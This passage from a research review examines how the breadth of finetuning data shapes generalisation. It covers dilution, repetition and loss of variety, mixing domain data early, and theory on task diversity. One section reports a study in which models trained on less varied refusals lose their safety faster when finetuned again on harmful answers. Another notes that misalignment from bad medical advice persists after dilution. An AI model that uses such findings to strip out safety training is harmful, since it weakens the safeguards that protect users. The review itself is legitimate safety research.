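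Researchers can also test whether a particular effect persists when they mix the narrow examples into broader training data. The result depends on what the other data is. Misalignment from bad medical advice persisted after a fivefold dilution with good advice, but the readable traces of false facts largely disappeared when web text made up half of the data.

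## Experiments that vary how broad the finetuning data are

When researchers dilute narrow examples with other text, they broaden the data, but they also enlarge the dataset, lengthen training, and reduce the narrow examples' share of each update. To isolate the effect of breadth, they would have to keep at least five other things the same: the number of examples, the number of training steps, how familiar the facts are, how often each answer occurs, and the pretraining seed. In the experiments described so far, each of the last four clearly affected the results.

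The pretraining seed takes the most compute of these to control, but using the same pretrained models for both sets saves a lot of it. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the pretrained model accounts for 74 per cent of the variance, as in Yang and Park's experiment. If five pretrained models are finetuned on the narrow set and five others on the broad one, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $8\sqrt{2/5} \approx 5.1$ points. If the same five models are finetuned on both sets, and each model's effect on accuracy is the same with either set, only the remaining 26 per cent of the variance contributes to the standard error, which is then $8\sqrt{0.26}\sqrt{2/5} \approx 2.6$ points.

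### Fifty people or a thousand

A simple test would compare finetuning on 1,000 birthplace questions about 50 people with finetuning on 1,000 questions about 1,000 people. The experimenters would choose 1,000 people whose birthplaces the pretrained model recalls some of the time, with 100 born in each of ten cities. The broad set would have one question about each person, using 20 different wordings equally often. The narrow set would ask about five randomly chosen people from each city, using all 20 wordings for each person.

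Every city is then the answer to 100 questions in both sets, and every wording occurs 50 times. With batches of 20, one pass through either set takes 50 steps. Both groups of finetuned models take the same test, half of it about new people from the ten cities and half about people from ten other cities. All twenty cities were equally familiar to the model before finetuning.

The hypotheses from earlier sections predict different results.

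| Hypothesis | New people, same ten cities | New people, other cities |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over depends only on how pretraining stored the facts | Both sets do equally well | Both sets do equally well |
| With fewer people, the model memorises instead of recalling | Broad set does better | Broad set does better |
| The model learns to give only the answers it trained on | Both do well | Both do badly |
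| Repeating the same facts causes the damage | Broad set does better, increasingly so with more passes | The same |
| The pretrained model matters more than the data | Seeds differ more than the two sets do | The same |

If the model trained on the broad set does better, the cause could still be that the narrow set repeats each birthplace 20 times per pass. Two further sets would help separate the effect of this repetition from the effect of covering more people. One has 50 questions, one for each of the 50 people, and shows what the model learns from them without rewording. The other has 20,000 questions, with all 20 wordings for each of the 1,000 people, so it has as much rewording per person as the narrow set.

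The experimenters could also ask 20 different questions about each of the 50 people, such as their birthplace, university and employer. The broad set would have one of these questions about each of the 1,000 people. Both sets would contain 1,000 different facts, 50 for each relation, and only the names would repeat. Matching the answer frequencies would be harder, though, because the experimenters would have to do it separately for every relation.

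A single random draw of 50 people may include several who are unusually famous, so the experimenters should repeat the draw several times. They should also decide in advance when to stop training, or report results throughout, because stopping when accuracy on the narrow set's own people is highest would favour memorisation.

### Repetition and lost variety

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, tried to separate the effects of repetition from those of a loss of variety. They were interested in training data that resemble benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because such data may raise test scores without improving the model in general. They pretrained a model of 0.6 billion parameters from random weights on about 1.2 trillion tokens, rather than finetuning an existing model.

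The repetition run used a random tenth of the data for the first half of training and showed each example ten times. In the reduced-variety run, another language model rewrote the data for the first half into more common words and standard forms, for instance by translating programs from several programming languages into one. Both runs used the original varied data in the second half. A fourth run used the varied data throughout but kept the learning rate high.

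They compared the networks by fitting an exponent to the distribution of each weight matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. Earlier work associates exponents between 2 and 6 with well-trained layers. The table gives the percentage of matrices in that range. Training returned to the varied data at about step 36,000.

| Training data | Step 2,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 72,000 |
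|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied throughout | 60.7 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| Repeated, then varied | 58.9 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.3 |
| Rewritten, then varied | 61.2 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| Varied, high learning rate | 62.1 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 61.2 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that a model largely recovers from repetition but less fully from lost variety. The table supports this only weakly. The percentages fit a total of 224 matrices, seven for each of the 32 layers, so the lasting gap after rewriting is three matrices. The run with repetition ended six matrices above the run with varied data, and changing the learning rate made a difference of 39 matrices. Zou and colleagues also found irregularities in the deeper attention layers after rewriting, which the totals would hide.

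It is also unclear how the measure relates to ability. In a separate experiment on a model that handles images and text, the team removed instructions that were repeated within the same training example. The share of matrices in the healthy range fell from 61.6 to 58.9 per cent, yet scores rose in four of five groups of benchmarks. Small changes in the exponents therefore can't substitute for testing what the models from the main experiment could do.

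Besides narrowing the data, the rewriting replaced text by many writers with the output of one language model, and recurring patterns in that output may have had separate effects.

### One refusal or many

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied the answers in a finetuning set while keeping the questions the same. The questions were harmful requests from a collection called HEx-PHI, and the desired answers were refusals. The four versions of the set ranged from least to most varied:

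- the same sentence every time, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"
- one of ten such sentences, chosen at random
- safe answers that the language model Qwen3-8B wrote for each request
- those answers after Qwen3-8B had rewritten them in ten styles, such as witty, poetic or technical

They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each version, then tried to undo the training with either harmful answers or a general set of instructions unrelated to safety. Models trained on more varied refusals reached higher safety scores. Among models with the same safety score, those trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even with the general instructions.

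They had predicted this from a formula for how one training step changes the probability $s$ that the model gives a safe answer. In the simplest case, where each token's score changes independently of the others, part of the change is proportional to

$$-s\sum_i r_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i u_i^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the probability that the next token is $i$ if the answer turns out safe, and $u_i$ is that probability if it turns out unsafe. The sum $\sum_i r_i^2$ is 1 if every refusal begins the same way and gets smaller as the openings become more varied. Huang and colleagues call this part of the change the rebound force, because it pulls a mostly safe model back. The rest of the change depends on the new training data.

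The ten sentences are less varied in this sense than they look. Four begin with "I'm", two with "I", two with "Sorry", one with "Unfortunately" and one with "Apologies". Treating each word as one token, the sum for a model that has learned these proportions is

$$0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$$

instead of the 0.10 that ten different openings would give. The formula still predicts that the pull at the first word is only about a quarter as strong as with the single sentence.

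The researchers could not measure these forces in a real model, so they present the results as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it. The four versions also differ in ways other than variety. Answers that Qwen3-8B wrote for a particular request are probably longer than a stock refusal and may give reasons, which could make them harder to undo. Comparing one sentence with ten mostly avoids this problem.

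The study also used all of HEx-PHI for both training and the safety test, so it measures how durable the new behaviour is on requests seen in training. It doesn't show whether varied refusals help a model recognise new kinds of harmful request.

### Adding inferred statements about the same entities

Researchers can also broaden a finetuning set by adding statements that follow from the ones already there, which adds no entities or new information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They compared finetuning with in-context learning, where the model reads the training set in its prompt and its weights stay the same.

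One test used 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities, written for an earlier study of whether models can reverse a fact. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model was given the description and had to choose the right name from four.

With the whole set in its prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After finetuning it got almost none right, although random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. It always preferred names that had followed a description in training. This looks like the range shift that Kazemi and colleagues found in T5, with the model here rejecting names that occur in the set but never as answers. A test whose correct answers were never answers in training can therefore make finetuning look worse than if the model had simply failed to learn the reversed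 fact.

Lampinen and colleagues added inferred statements by having a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also showed the model the whole training set along with one of its documents, and asked what followed from that document given the others. A model finetuned on the enlarged set did about as well on the celebrity test as a model given the original set in its prompt.

Another dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with made-up words in place of real ones, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. The wrong options in the test were words that appeared in the same kind of statement about other categories, so preferring answers seen in training helped a model less. Models finetuned on the original documents scored somewhat better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because they could also infer the answer from other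 statements about each category. In-context learning did better, and finetuning with the added statements often did better still.

The hardest questions were about categories for which the training set gave only the larger category they belonged to. For instance, if gruds are abmes and abmes are warm-blooded, the model should conclude that gruds are warm-blooded. Even in-context learning helped little on these questions.

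Because the words are made up, the model can't have learned any of the facts before finetuning, which controls for familiarity better than most of the experiments on real entities do. But the results come from a single pretrained model. The enlarged set also has more examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from new kinds of statement and how much from more training on the same facts. This hardly matters to a team that wants to use a finetuned model, since they wouldn't have to collect anything for the added text.

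### More models helped, more benchmarks did not

Broadening a training set in one way can help where broadening it in another has no effect. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent would complete a task from the record of the agent's actions and the responses it received. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The records came from three agents and three benchmarks, covering customer service, calls to software functions and medical diagnosis.

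The researchers trained the network on records from one or two agents and tested it on records of another agent doing new tasks. The scores are AUROCs, for which chance is 0.5.

| Agent in the test | Trained on one other agent | Trained on both other agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.768 or 0.776 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.814 or 0.820 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.763 or 0.826 | 0.837 |

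The average score rose from 0.795 to 0.835. The network did no better than one with random weights on benchmarks missing from training, however many other benchmarks it had trained on. Training on all three benchmarks together was no better than training on each one separately.

Gill and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and added records that covered the same tasks, so they attribute the gain to the variety of agents. But adding a second agent also roughly doubled the number of different records. A control with twice as many records from one agent would show how much that contributed. With only three benchmarks, the other result may just mean that two benchmarks are too few to learn what successful work has in common across subjects.

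The network is a small classifier trained from scratch on top of a fixed text encoder, so the numbers don't transfer to finetuned language models. Still, someone who counted only the data sources would have expected both additions to help.

The next table shows how far these four studies meet the controls.

| Study | Number of examples | Training steps | Familiarity | Answer frequencies | Pretraining seeds |
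|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Equal, but fewer distinct ones with repetition | Equal | Not applicable, trained from scratch | Not controlled | No comparison across seeds |
| Huang and colleagues | Same requests | Compared at equal safety scores | Same requests, different answers | Varied on purpose | Three orders of the data, one pretrained version of each model |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Same facts, but more examples after adding statements | Not comparable with in-context learning | Invented entities | Controlled only in some tests | One model |
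| Gill and colleagues | More records with more agents | Equal | Not applicable, trained from scratch | Equal numbers of successes and failures | Three seeds for the classifier |

### Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning

The breadth of finetuning data was also part of a dispute about training methods. Chu and colleagues argued in 2025 that supervised finetuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. In one of their tasks, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning made models better at the game under the new rule, and supervised finetuning made them worse.

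With a jack, a six and two fours, for example, the training rule allows

$$10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24$$

while under the test rule the player needs something like

$$4 \times (11 - 6) + 4 = 24$$

The prompt explained how to count the cards, but the explanation was the same in every training example. A model that ignored it and always counted the jack as 10 would have fitted the data perfectly. The data did not separate the intended rule from this shortcut, just as the set of 50 people did not separate the name from the birthplace.

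*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the failure to these fixed prompts. Supervised finetuning with varied instructions generalised to new ones without doing worse on the old ones. Varied instructions weren't enough for harder puzzles, but adding worked-out reasoning to the training answers helped. Using both did as well as reinforcement learning or better.

This weakens the claim that supervised finetuning can only memorise, but it doesn't show that the two methods generalise equally well from the same narrow data. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, which differ even when the prompt stays the same. Supervised finetuning usually offers one fixed answer to each prompt. Even with fixed prompts, then, the answers vary more in reinforcement learning, which may account for some of its advantage.

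### Domain data early or late

In the experiments described so far, the narrow data came at the end of training or in a separate stage. A company with specialised text could also mix it into pretraining, if it can afford to pretrain a model. Experiments published in March 2026 compared the two approaches using 300-million-token collections on music notation, mathematical proofs and chemistry.

They pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. In some runs all of this was general text, and in others up to 5 per cent came from the specialised collection. At 5 per cent, the model went through the collection about 33 times. They then finetuned each model on the collection alone until the model's loss on held-out text of the same kind stopped falling.

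| Collection | Reduction in final loss from early mixing | Tokens needed to match 200 billion tokens of general pretraining | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 114 billion | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 128 billion | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 143 billion | 23% |

The last column compares the smaller model, after early mixing, with a larger one that was trained on the collection only in finetuning. The smaller model did better on proofs. Early mixing also reduced forgetting of general text. The reductions in loss look small, but they accompanied gains of up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and up to 4 on a test of music theory.

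Models with early mixing saw the collection far more often overall. The other models could not have caught up by repeating it more often at the end, because finetuning stopped only when further passes no longer helped. The other models' loss on held-out text began to rise after about five passes. When the specialised examples were mixed with general text during pretraining, the model could go through them dozens of times before it overfitted. Even at the same loss on the training examples, models with early mixing had a lower loss on new examples.

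The gain was larger when the collection differed more from the rest of the pretraining text. When the researchers cut the share of Japanese in the general text from 10 to 0.1 per cent, the gain from adding English-to-Japanese translations early rose from about 2 to 5 per cent.

Too much repetition eventually does harm in pretraining as well. To predict when, the researchers wrote the loss on held-out specialised text as a sum of the training loss and a growing gap between training and test:

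$$L(T) = C + A\,T^{-a} + G\,T^{g}$$

Here $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and the other quantities are positive and depend on the share of specialised text, apart from $A$, which is constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which more training starts to hurt:

$$T^* = \left(\frac{a\,A}{g\,G}\right)^{1/(a+g)}$$

A larger share of specialised text makes the gap grow faster, so the loss starts rising sooner. The researchers used runs with shares of up to 5 per cent to predict, correctly, that a model trained with a 10 per cent share of music would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. They also predicted that a 2 per cent share would overtake a 5 per cent share at around 280 billion tokens.

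Small collections are therefore a problem. If repeats of a 3-million-token collection make up only 0.1 per cent of 200 billion training tokens, the model sees the collection about 67 times. Mixing in such a small collection early could make the finetuned model worse. For a collection of 30 million tokens, adding it only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, at a share of 1 per cent, worked better. The model then saw it about seven times.

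When general text made up a tenth of the finetuning data, the models overfitted more slowly. They still did worse than models trained on the music early and finetuned without general text.

Most people who finetune a model can't repeat its pretraining. For them, these results mainly suggest that finetuning on specialised text unlike the pretraining data will help less than mixing that text into pretraining would have. The advantage of early mixing grew with model size up to 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, but this doesn't show what happens in models many times larger.

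### What theory predicts about the variety of tasks

Mathematical work on in-context learning gives a more exact answer to when variety should help, though for a very simple kind of task. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied a model with one layer of linear attention. Its prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where

$$y_i = w^\top x_i + \text{noise}$$

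and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Each task has its own list of weights $w$, which the model must infer from the pairs.

Suppose that in half of the training tasks $y$ depends only on the first number in $x$, and in the other half only on the second. With enough pairs in the prompt, the trained model can also solve a task where $y$ depends on both, although no such task ever occurred in training. In general, it solves any task whose $w$ is a combination of directions from the training tasks, and its error falls to the level of the noise. If the test tasks point away from all the training directions at an angle $\theta$, the error approaches

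$$q\,\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where $q$ is the number of directions that the training tasks cover and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. With ten directions, an angle of 30 degrees adds 2.5 to the error and a right angle adds 10. Longer prompts don't help.

The threshold therefore depends on which directions the tasks cover. Once the model has learned the directions it trained on, more tasks widen the range it can handle only if they cover a new direction. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a small GPT-2-style transformer.

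They also derive how much faster a model learns from two groups of tasks that share some directions. Training on such problems usually begins with a long plateau in which the loss hardly falls. The shared directions come up in both groups, so the model learns them first, and the others then follow quickly. If $m$ directions are shared and $k$ belong to only one group, dividing their formulas for the length of the plateau gives, for very small initial weights,

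$$\frac{t_{\text{two groups}}}{t_{\text{one group}}} \approx \frac{(2m+k)\left(\sqrt{m+k}-\sqrt{m}\right)}{k\sqrt{m+k}}$$

With three shared directions out of twelve, the plateau is about 17 per cent shorter than with a single group of tasks that covers all the directions evenly. With no shared directions, the plateau is equally long, so variety doesn't speed up learning. The formulas rely on an approximation of how the weights grow, so the exact percentage matters less than the need for shared structure.

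That need might explain why adding agents helped Gill and colleagues' classifier but adding benchmarks did not, if agents working on the same tasks have more in common than tasks from different benchmarks do. But the theory covers neither that case nor the recall of facts. Its models also learn from scratch, whereas a pretrained model may already have learned directions that its finetuning data leave out.
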